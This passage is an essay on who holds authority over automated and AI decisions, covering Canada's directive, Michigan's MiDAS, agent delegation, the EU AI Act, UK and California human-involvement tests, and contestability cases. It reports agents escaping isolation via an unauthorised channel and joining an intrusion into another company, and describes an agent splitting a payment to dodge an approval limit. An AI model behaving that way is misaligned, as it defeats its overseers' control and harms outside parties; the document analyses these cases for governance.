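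Even where a statute plainly allows a computer to decide, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it does. In October 2025 Australia's Information Commissioner checked the websites of 23 federal agencies with such authority. The percentages in Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting* work out to four agencies that disclosed automated decision-making in the information they must publish about their functions, nine that mentioned it without confirming that they used it, and ten that didn't mention it. None had published a policy on it. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must list in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make alone using personal information, according to Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More*. The required disclosures don't include the official responsible.

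### Canada's four impact levels

Before a federal system goes into use, Canada limits what it may decide. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, issued the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019 and amended it in 2023 and 2025. The directive requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a system to make or support administrative decisions. The assessment is a questionnaire, and its score places the system at one of four levels.

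| Level | Expected effects | Who may make the final decision | Extra approval needed to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system | None |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system | None |
| III | High, ongoing and difficult to reverse | A person | The deputy head, a department's most senior official |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | A person | The Treasury Board |

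Under the Directive, approving a system and deciding a case are different powers. At Level III, the deputy head approves the system once and a caseworker makes each final decision. A deeming clause could attribute every refusal to the same deputy head without requiring that person to have approved anything.

The department itself answers the questions that determine a system's score. A score from 51% to 75% means Level III, but the method takes 15% off if the department has enough safeguards in place. A system that starts at 55% therefore drops to Level II, where the Directive no longer requires a person to make the final decision or the deputy head to approve the system. Rewarding departments for taking precautions is reasonable, but the reduction also means that good documentation and testing can replace a human decision-maker.

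Even at Levels III and IV, the person who makes the final decision may approve the system's recommendation without scrutiny, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to detect fraud. Until August 2015 the system could also make a finding of fraud without anyone considering the case. It compared what a claimant had reported with employers' records and, if they differed, sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the claimant no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could treat that as grounds for a finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 in repayment and penalties, before interest.

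The agency later reviewed these findings twice, so accounts of the case give two different error rates. The first review covered 22,427 findings that the system had made alone and found that 93% were wrong. A fuller review, finished in 2017, covered 40,195 such findings and reversed 85% of them, or about 34,000. It also covered 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part and reversed 44% of those.

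The figures can't establish that human involvement halved the error rate, because the agency hadn't assigned cases to staff at random. The cases that reached staff may have been easier to judge or more likely to involve fraud. Nearly 10,000 findings were wrong even though staff took part in them, so whatever the staff did was a weak safeguard.

The agency could tell from its records which findings staff had taken part in. Nobody had considered the cases of 40,195 people accused of fraud. The decisions that mattered came earlier, when people at the agency and its contractors agreed on how to compare the records, what to do when a claimant didn't reply, and that a finding could go out without review. Whoever decided to treat silence as grounds for a finding of fraud determined more outcomes than any examiner did.

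Claimants who went to court had to trace the findings back to those people, and some sued both agency officials and the companies that had worked on the system. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action over the findings, but the settlement didn't identify who had decided to issue them without review.

### What a standing instruction must state

MiDAS repeatedly made one kind of judgement under fixed rules. An AI agent working under a standing instruction carries out a series of actions without approval for each one, and may choose some of them itself. Giving that instruction is often the last time a person exercises authority, so the instruction needs to be as detailed as a formal delegation.

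Suppose a manager at the hypothetical agency tells an agent to ask claimants for missing documents and close a claim if nothing arrives within 30 days. The instruction should cover at least six points.

| Matter | What the agency would write down |
|---|---|
| Grantor | The head of claims processing, under a named delegation from the chief executive |
| Scope | Request documents and close incomplete claims, but never refuse a claim on its merits |
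| Limits | No more than 60 closures a week, and none where the claimant has asked for more time |
| Expiry | Ends after six months unless the office-holder renews it |
| Sub-delegation | May use the vendor's document-reading agent, which may read files but not change them |
| Revocation | The head of claims processing or the chief executive may withdraw it at any time |

Limits need careful wording because an agent may follow an instruction literally and still defeat its purpose. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) cites an example from earlier research in which a treasurer may pay invoices but needs a department head's consent above $500. If the instruction doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each payment or each invoice, an agent could settle a $900 invoice in two payments of $450 without asking anyone.

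The manager's choice of objective also matters, because closing claims helps if she asks the agent to reduce the backlog but counts as failure if she asks it to complete as many files as possible. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that authority over such systems lies mainly with those who set objectives and trade-offs, and that a reviewer at the end sees only the effects of those choices. He illustrates this with a hypothetical city rather than data, but the history of MiDAS supports his argument.

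Sub-delegation is easy to overlook. Lawyers generally presume that a person who holds a delegated power can't pass it on unless the grantor or the law allows it. Software has no such presumption, so an agent can give work to any other agent it can reach. Unless something narrows the permissions at each step, the second agent may end up with the first one's full access.

### Why the instruction outlasts the grantor

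When people leave their jobs, the permissions they set up usually remain in the software. The manager might leave in March while her agent goes on closing 60 claims a week. If nobody reviews the agent until September, 26 weeks later, it will have closed 1,560 claims under the authority of someone who no longer works there.

This may be lawful. Institutions often attach delegations to offices so that work doesn't stop whenever someone resigns, and on that basis the manager's successor is now the grantor. But she may not know that the agent exists. She has formal authority over the 1,560 closures but has had no influence on any of them. Recording the office as well as the person's name would show who had inherited the instruction. An expiry date would make her review the instruction, because the agent's permission would end unless she renewed it.

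The EU's delegation of rule-making power to the Commission renews automatically unless someone objects, which is defensible when a parliament and a council are watching. For an agent that nobody may be watching, automatic renewal would make an expiry date pointless. Revoking an agent's authority also doesn't undo the decisions it has already made. The 1,560 claims stay closed until someone with the power to reverse decisions reopens them, and withdrawing permission on paper doesn't stop an agent that is already running.

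### Proposals for recording an agent's authority

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that a computer can check. One digital token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records that the user has delegated certain tasks to the agent, within stated limits. A website or database can check the tokens before it lets the agent act. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, established protocols that let people log in to one service with an account from another.

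These tokens would show that the manager had authorised the agent, but not that she had the right to. If her login lets her close any claim in the country but her written delegation covers only one region, she could issue a valid token for closures she has no authority to make. An institution would have to link each token to the written delegations it has issued, which is more an administrative task than a cryptographic one.

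The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the same technical problem. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a non-binding concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The centre asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents, control what they can access, and link their actions to the people they act for. It plans to use the comments in considering a possible demonstration project.

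Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy before deployment, allocate responsibility among the people and companies involved, and choose checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. It could help the invented agency decide who should approve closures, and the token design could help the agency's computers enforce that choice.

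Shariff tries to connect written authority with practice. He would describe each grant of authority with six elements: an actor, an action, an object, a bounded context, a chain of justification, and a number for how far an organisation's documented authority differs from its real authority. He suggests estimating that number by comparing decision logs with documented authority, mapping informal networks and conducting structured interviews. No other proposal here would measure that gap. But expiry and revocation are not named among the six elements, though the bounded context might include them. Shariff also concedes that a relation with a single object can't yet represent multi-step obligations.

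Shariff also acknowledges that the method is a proposal and that he has not yet run the pilot he plans. The token design has better support because its underlying protocols have been used for years, though with people and ordinary software. That use shows that computers can check a signed permission, but not that institutions will issue the right permissions to agents or withdraw them on time. Singapore's advice and NIST's questions may well be sensible, but neither document tests whether authority over agents stays where an institution has put it.

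An incident in July 2026 shows why testing matters. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. They found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided tasks among themselves. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. No person had allowed the agents to pass work to one another, and a clause forbidding it would have done little to stop them while the channel was open.

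Törnberg concludes that identifiable people or organisations must be accountable for the agents they operate, with records of what the agents did and which models they ran on. The agents themselves can't be held accountable because operators can copy, replace or reconfigure them. He presents his principles as hypotheses and proposes to test them by running matched groups of agents under different rules. An institution could try something similar on a small scale before giving an agent power over real claims. It could tell the agent in a test system not to delegate, then check the logs to see whether it did.

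## The power to override a system's output

When critics ask what protects people from a system's mistakes, institutions often answer that a person can override its output. This protects people only if the person with that power notices a mistake and is free to act on it, and an institution can grant the power in writing when neither is true.

### May override, or must approve

A power to override lets people correct a system's errors, while a required approval stops the system from acting until somebody agrees. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, which draws this distinction, describes a system that either completes a determination or suspends it for a person to review, depending on the risk. In a test on 11 appeals over health insurers' refusals to authorise treatment, it suspended the determinations it had got wrong. Two simpler systems each let five or six wrong determinations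 through without alerting anyone. The test was very small, and it couldn't show whether a reviewer would have corrected the suspended determinations.

Reviewers at the invented benefits agency have the power to override the system's output. Suppose the agency instead required their approval before any claim went on hold. Reviewers with 250 hours can study 500 files for 30 minutes each, but they would have only three minutes per file if they had to cover all 5,000 proposed holds. Every hold would have a signed approval, but reviewers would have had time to review hardly any of the files properly.

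The default would matter here too. If the agency kept paying until a reviewer approved the hold, a backlog would cost it money, but if it paid nobody until a reviewer approved the payment, a backlog would leave claimants waiting to be paid.

### "Authority" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses both arrangements. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 14(4) lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

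| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | What could prevent it at the invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The vendor never mentions that scores are unreliable for self-employed claimants |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on outputs automatically | Reviewers hear only that the model is very accurate |
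| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The screen shows "83" and no reasons |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Releasing a claim needs a team leader's signature |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt | Only the vendor can switch the model off |

Article 14(4)(d) provides a power to override a system's output. Article 14(5) adds a required approval for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it can be absent in some of the settings where a false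 match would do the most harm.

A provider can build a "release" button, but only the deployer can authorise a reviewer to use it. Article 26(2), which the European Commission reproduces among the deployer's duties, therefore lists authority beside competence, training and support. A reviewer can have the other three and still lack authority. Suppose a reviewer with ten years' experience and a week's training on the model finds that the model was wrong to hold a claim. She has the file, the time and a colleague to consult, but under office rules she can release only claims below €500 on her own. For larger claims, she can only recommend release to the team leader, who has the power to override the hold.

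Article 26(2) doesn't specify how much authority is "necessary". The authority must presumably cover what Article 14(4)(d) describes, since a system that lets the reviewer disregard a score is of little use if her employer forbids her to do so. On that reading, the agency could comply by assigning oversight of larger claims to the team leader, provided he looks at them. A record that named the reviewer as overseer of every claim would be harder to defend.

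### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

The EU AI Act requires human oversight. In the UK and California, a person's involvement determines whether other duties apply, which gives institutions a reason to claim that a person was involved.

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the country's version of GDPR Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must give that person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Since 5 February 2026 the UK has generally permitted these decisions with safeguards, which Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, describes as the reverse of the EU's default. The UK keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive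 data, such as health records.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and it lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on which kinds of involvement count. The same section sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. If an officer could have opened a file but never did, the decision would pass that test but almost certainly fail the general one.

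Most of the detail comes from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says that the reviewer should meet the ICO's criteria for every decision she makes about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. The people who design a system don't count as human involvement either, because they did their work long before the decision. The organisation should record how a person took part.

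The ICO also requires the involvement to come before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. This would be a problem for the invented agency if it were in the UK, because its model puts a claim on hold immediately and a reviewer sees the claim later. If the hold is itself a significant decision, all 5,000 holds are solely automated, including those that a reviewer later studied for half an hour. The agency could still have reviewers, but it would have to give all those claimants the safeguards.

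The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports a similar gap between description and practice among employers. Most thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. But the evidence suggested that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In the ICO's case study, a manager trained to review every score studies the "green" candidates, looks at some of the "amber" ones and glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, although the manager clicked the button. One recruitment round can therefore include both solely automated decisions and decisions with meaningful human involvement, so stating that "a hiring manager makes all decisions" would be wrong about many applicants.

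EPIC, an American privacy group, thinks the test covers too little. It told the ICO that an organisation could escape the rules by having someone press a button after the system had made all the important decisions. The ICO's treatment of the red candidates partly answers this, since pressing a button isn't enough. But the employer is the first to judge whether its own involvement is enough, as under New York City's hiring law, and a rejected candidate can't see how long anyone spent on her answers.

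The criteria are also still provisional. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In November, the Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on automated decision-making as forthcoming.

### California's narrower rules

California's regulation itself defines what counts as human involvement. The rules cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition, under which a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to decide "without human involvement". To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information,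 and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, confirms that the final rules kept all three requirements.

Earlier drafts covered many more systems. In 2023 the state's privacy agency, the CPPA, proposed covering any system that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part", according to the National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November*. The next draft covered tools that were a "key factor" in a person's decision. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that critics feared the rules would apply to spreadsheets and calculators, and that the agency narrowed them in response.

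Removing the "key factor" test narrowed the rules considerably. The final rules do not cover a lender whose staff follow a score in 95% of cases, provided those staff understand the score, analyse each file and have the authority to disagree. Under the earlier draft, the score's influence could have brought the lender within the rules whatever its staff did.

| | UK | California |
|---|---|---|
| Where the criteria are | Draft guidance on a statute already in force | The regulation, whose duties apply from 1 January 2027 |
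| Knowledge | Training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Information | Takes account of the data and factors behind the decision | Analyses the output and any other relevant information |
| Authority | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to make or change the decision |
| Influence | Reviews at a point where it can have an actual impact on the outcome | No separate requirement |

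California's rules would not apply to a benefits agency. They generally cover for-profit businesses that pass a size or data threshold, such as annual revenue above $25 million, according to Wilson Elser's *California's ADMT Regulations*.

Both tests, like Article 26(2), require the reviewer to have authority, which an institution can show with a job description. Neither test sets a minimum number of the system's errors that the reviewer must catch.

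### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that these policies rest on an assumption lawmakers have rarely checked. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and papers about American risk-scoring tools. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input, though none of the seven defined it precisely.

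1. **People oversee algorithms poorly.** They tend to defer to automated advice, and when they do depart from it they often make the result worse. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention, and they were often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more.
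2. **Oversight rules therefore legitimise flawed systems.** A promised human check makes officials and the public comfortable with a tool they would otherwise question. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had doubts about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, but let judges use it in sentencing because they kept their discretion.
3. **The rules also shift blame.** After Detroit police arrested a Black man on a false facial-recognition match, the police chief and the vendors blamed the investigators. The chief had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the vendors had more control over whether police used such a system than the investigators did.
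4. **Institutions should therefore justify the system before they use it.** An agency would have to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision and that its reviewers can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the justification.

Green's explanation for the first step is that an agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. If so, giving reviewers more authority wouldn't help much, because a reviewer who can't tell a good prediction from a bad one will use that authority badly.

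The second and third steps depend less on this evidence than they seem to. Green argues that some systems would be unacceptable even with perfect reviewers, because a tool can violate rights however accurate it is, and that leaders would still find it easier to avoid responsibility. Evidence that reviewers do their work well therefore weakens his argument but doesn't refute it.

For high-stakes uses only, he would have developers test how laypeople use the algorithm in a laboratory, then test practitioners, and have the agency keep monitoring its staff after adoption. As an example of public approval, he cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report and get the City Council's consent before they use surveillance technology. A trial with a few hundred old files would be cheap compared with the income that the invented agency delays for 5,000 people each year,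 though a small agency might reasonably object to the cost.

### Evidence that reviewers can catch errors

The best-known counterexample comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a score that predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020, as Green acknowledges, that staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. The researchers could test this because a fault had made the tool display some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow those scores, even though the county required a supervisor's approval for overrides.

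This is direct evidence from people doing their real jobs, so it is more persuasive than an experiment with volunteers. But it comes from one office, and a score distorted by a software fault may stand out more than an ordinary bad prediction. The evidence shows that skilled staff can catch errors, so Green's first step is too strong if it means that people can't catch them at all.

Other findings suggest that results depend on how the institution arranges the work. Green cites studies in which people did better when they had to reach a preliminary view before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time than systems that supported deliberation. When a system that gave direct answers later gave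 wrong guidance, people were worse at spotting even obvious mistakes. He also cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, such as when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided. The article is an opinion piece and gives no sample sizes or effect sizes for his experiments, so readers can't tell how large the effects were.

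If his findings hold, a reviewer who performs well in her first month may perform worse by the end of the year, because she has seen mostly correct scores and stopped checking them. An agency that tested its staff only before launch would miss this decline.

Some of Green's evidence has a further problem. A judge who departs from a risk score hasn't necessarily made an error, because she must weigh matters that the score leaves out. It is much harder to defend treating Black defendants more harshly than other defendants with the same score on those grounds. But showing that people override badly requires a standard for a good override, and for many decisions nobody agrees on one. The mixed evidence still favours Green's practical proposal. If reviewers do well in Allegheny and badly elsewhere, an agency can't rely on either result and has to find out how well its own reviewers do.

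### Why the override rate proves little

Many institutions look first at how often reviewers disagree with the system. Green notes that European and British data protection regulators warned in guidance that decisions may count as solely automated when people agree with an algorithm too often. The warning is sensible, but the rate of agreement depends on both how many mistakes the system makes and how well people review its output.

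Suppose two benefits agencies each have an experienced team re-examine 200 held claims from scratch. Each team decides which holds were wrong and compares its answers with the reviewers' decisions.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims re-examined | 200 | 200 |
| Wrongly held | 60 | 10 |
| Wrongly held, and released by reviewers | 9 | 9 |
| Rightly held, but released by reviewers | 1 | 1 |
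| Release rate | 10 of 200 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Errors that reviewers caught | 9 of 60 (15%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Wrongful holds left in place | 51 | 1 |

Agencies A and B would both report that reviewers override the system in 5% of cases, even though A's reviewers miss most of a bad model's mistakes and B's reviewers catch nearly all the mistakes of a better model.

Checking only the overrides wouldn't reveal this. Reviewers at each agency released ten claims and were right about nine, so a manager who read only those files would conclude that both teams had excellent judgement. Each team also left 190 claims on hold. Of those holds, 51 were wrong at A, or about 27%, compared with one at B. If the samples are typical of each agency's 5,000 holds a year, reviewers leave about 1,275 people wrongly on hold each year at A and about 25 at B.

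B's 90% is based on ten errors, so one more missed claim would have reduced it to 80%. An agency with an accurate model needs a larger sample to measure its reviewers, because the model makes fewer mistakes for them to catch. The re-examiners should work without seeing the score, or they may make the same mistakes as the reviewers.

A minimum override rate would make matters worse. If a regulator required B to release at least 20% of held claims, B's reviewers would have to release 40 of the 200. Only ten were wrongly held, so at least 30 of the releases would be mistakes. A could meet the same target by releasing 40 claims at random, about 12 of which would have been wrongly held.

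### Whether staff can use the power

Working conditions can show whether reviewers have a real chance to disagree, often before anyone has re-examined a file. Time is the easiest condition to measure. If the agency's software records when a reviewer opens and closes a file, a manager can compare the time spent with the time the work should take. An average can hide the problem the ICO found among employers, so the manager should look separately at the claims with the highest scores. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on a claim that scored 81 and 40 seconds on one that scored 97 is letting the model's score determine the outcome of the second claim.

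Access to evidence matters as much. A reviewer who sees only a score and a name can't assess the hold, even if she has the authority to override it. She needs the claimant's documents and the facts that raised the score, and sometimes a way to ask the claimant a question. The agency can check which documents reviewers open before they confirm a hold. If they rarely open any, they have probably either lost the habit or learned that the documents don't help.

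A workload target can limit overrides even if it includes no rule about them. Suppose a reviewer must finish 40 held claims in an eight-hour day. Confirming a hold takes her 10 minutes, but releasing one takes 34 because she must write a justification and get a supervisor's approval. Confirming all 40 would take 400 minutes, leaving 80. Each release takes 24 minutes longer than a confirmation, so she can release at most three claims a day, or 7.5%, and still meet her target. At agency A, where 30% of holds are wrong, she would need to release 12 on a typical day.

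Requiring a written reason for a release is defensible, since it deters careless overrides and leaves a record. But if confirming a hold needs only a click, agreeing with the system takes reviewers less work than disagreeing. The agency could ask for a sentence of explanation either way, or give reviewers extra time for each release. Spatola makes the general point that people stop questioning a system when doing so is more trouble than it seems to be worth.

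A reviewer may also be penalized later for overriding the system. If she releases a claim that turns out to be fraudulent, the file contains her name and her reasons for disagreeing with the model, but if she follows the system's recommendation and leaves an honest claimant on hold for three months, her manager may never hear of it. A reviewer who wants to keep her job will learn to worry more about releasing a fraudulent claim than about delaying an honest one. The agency can look for such penalties by comparing the appraisals, promotions and transfers of reviewers who release many claims with those of colleagues who release few. It should also check how often supervisors refuse a release and whether they give reasons, because a reviewer whose requests are repeatedly refused without explanation is likely to stop making them, even though she still has the power to override on paper.

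## The power to contest and reverse a decision

When reviewers miss a system's mistake, the person affected has to challenge the decision afterwards. Her challenge can succeed only if five things happen in order:

1. She learns that the institution used a system in her case.
2. She gets reasons that are specific enough to answer.
3. She reaches a reviewer while a reversal would still help her.
4. The reviewer can see the evidence, including how the system arrived at its output.
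5. The reviewer can change the result.

A person has to get through all five links, so a link that fails for everybody blocks every case. Partial failures also compound. If each link works for 80% of the people who have a good case, and the failures are unrelated, only about 33% of them get through all five (0.8⁵).

Suppose the invented benefits agency's model gives a claimant a score of 86 because it matched her with another woman's tax record. The agency writes to her that a model put her claim on hold because her reported income differs from other records. She appeals within a week to an officer who has full power to release the claim, and she shows him bank statements that prove her income. But his screen shows only the score, and he can't ask the vendor how it arose, so he never sees the other woman's tax record. He has to choose between a score that his managers call accurate and documents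 from someone marked as suspicious by that score, and he leaves the claim on hold. The agency could still truthfully tell an auditor that every claimant may appeal to an officer with the power to reverse a hold.

### A refused phone contract and a secret formula

EU law connects the right to reasons with the right to contest. When the GDPR permits an automated decision on the basis of a contract or a person's consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person at least to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22) that the main purpose of the GDPR's right to meaningful information about an automated decision's logic is to help people use these rights effectively.

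A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to rate her as insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, citing trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that her score gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that showed very good credit, although the operator had refused her for bad credit. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the court's decision, nevertheless found that the company had explained enough, and CK went to court again.

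An expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court thought CK needed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice instead held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data, concisely and in a form she can understand. A complex formula would not meet that standard, and neither would a detailed account of every step. She must be able to tell which of her data the company used, and the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The invented agency could tell the claimant in its letter that her score would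 have been 62 instead of 86 without a particular tax record. She would then know what to dispute, which she probably couldn't have worked out from the formula.

The word "actually" matters because a company can clearly explain a calculation that wasn't used in the decision. If the good score sent to CK differed from the score that led to the refusal, the company had to explain the difference.

A company also can't decide for itself that trade secrecy or the protection of other people's personal data outweighs the right to an explanation. It must give the information it considers protected to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision had, as a rule, excluded access that would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a provision, because the interests must be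 balanced case by case and a member state can't fix the result in advance.

This arrangement protects vendors from having to publish their formulas, but CK may have to rely on an official to check a calculation she never sees. That check is of little use if nobody at the authority can understand the calculation. The Court's answer also came more than five years after the Austrian judgment against the company, and few people would pursue a case that long over a €10 phone contract.

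### Explanations when a person took part

The GDPR right that CK relied on concerns automated decisions. The EU AI Act adds a right that can also apply when a person made the decision with a system's help. Article 86, as reproduced by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that a deployer makes based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

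The deployer must then give her a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Explaining the system's role includes saying who decided. At the agency, an accurate answer might be that the model put the claim on hold and that a reviewer could have released it but never opened the file. The claimant would learn almost nothing from "Our reviewers are supported by AI." The agency can give the accurate answer only if its decision records show whether anyone opened the file.

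National or EU law may create exceptions to Article 86, and the right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. It entitles people to an explanation but doesn't give them anyone to appeal to. An article published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the right may have little practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. The European consumer organisation BEUC is more hopeful, and its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. BEUC is an advocate, but its reading matches the purpose that the Court of Justice found in the GDPR right.

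It is also uncertain when people can start using the right. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's page on Article 86. The EU has since postponed deployers' duties for Annex III systems to December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so the delay may not cover it.

### The Houston teachers' case

Houston teachers facing dismissal had a right to a hearing under Texas law. They could bring a representative, cross-examine witnesses, present their own evidence to a hearing examiner and argue before the school board, but they couldn't check the main evidence against them.

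Starting in the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District rated many teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system licensed from the software company SAS. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the software compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average. It divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five ratings. Scores below −2 counted as "well below" average, so −2.01 and −1.99 received different ratings, although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them. Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

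The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, according to Education Week (2017). The evidence showed that SAS kept its algorithms secret from both the district and teachers. The district didn't check the scores or hire anyone else to do so, and it conceded that teachers couldn't reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get.

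Correcting a score was just as hard. SAS calculated the scores, and the district told teachers that changing one teacher's information would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the entire district, which might change every other teacher's result. A hearing examiner could listen to a teacher who said her score was wrong but had no way to recalculate it. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith concluded that, because each score depended on the others, a teacher couldn't verify hers without the data behind all of them.

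Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests. They could question the laboratory's director but couldn't retest the samples, which had been destroyed. An appeals court found their hearings unfair. The teachers were in much the same position. The district replied that the score was only one factor and that a hearing officer could ignore it. Smith wrote that this "beggars belief" when official policy used the same score to identify the teachers who should leave.

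He refused to dismiss the teachers' claim of procedural due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes away something protected, such as a job. He dismissed their other three claims, including one that the scores had no rational connection to the aim of employing effective teachers. The test for a rational connection is very lenient and allows governments to use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' experts had agreed that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The surviving claim therefore concerned whether teachers could check that SAS had calculated their scores correctly, and a teacher could win on that point without showing that the scores were a poor measure of teaching.

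The judge's ruling let the claim proceed but didn't resolve it, and the two sides settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said that, in practice, the settlement ended dismissals based on the scores because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. That is the winning side's account, and the district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

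Smith also dealt with trade secrets differently from the Court of Justice. He didn't order SAS to show its algorithms to anyone. He wrote that if secrecy made a fair hearing impossible, the proper remedy was to overturn the district's policy and leave the trade secrets protected. An institution in that position has to stop using the score if it can't get an explanation for it.

### Appeal to a person or to a second machine

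An institution could send appeals to another automated step. This would cost little, and appeals might be decided the same day, but how well it works depends on what went wrong in the original decision.

| What went wrong | Running the same model again | Asking a person who can see the file |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk entered an income of €24,000 instead of €2,400 | Gives a new result once someone corrects the entry | Can correct the entry and the result |
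| The model used another woman's tax record | Repeats the mistake | Can notice that the record belongs to someone else |
| The model misjudges self-employed people | Repeats the mistake | Can judge this claim on its facts, but the model stays the same |
| The cut-off is too low | Applies the same cut-off | Can release this claim, but may have no power over the cut-off |

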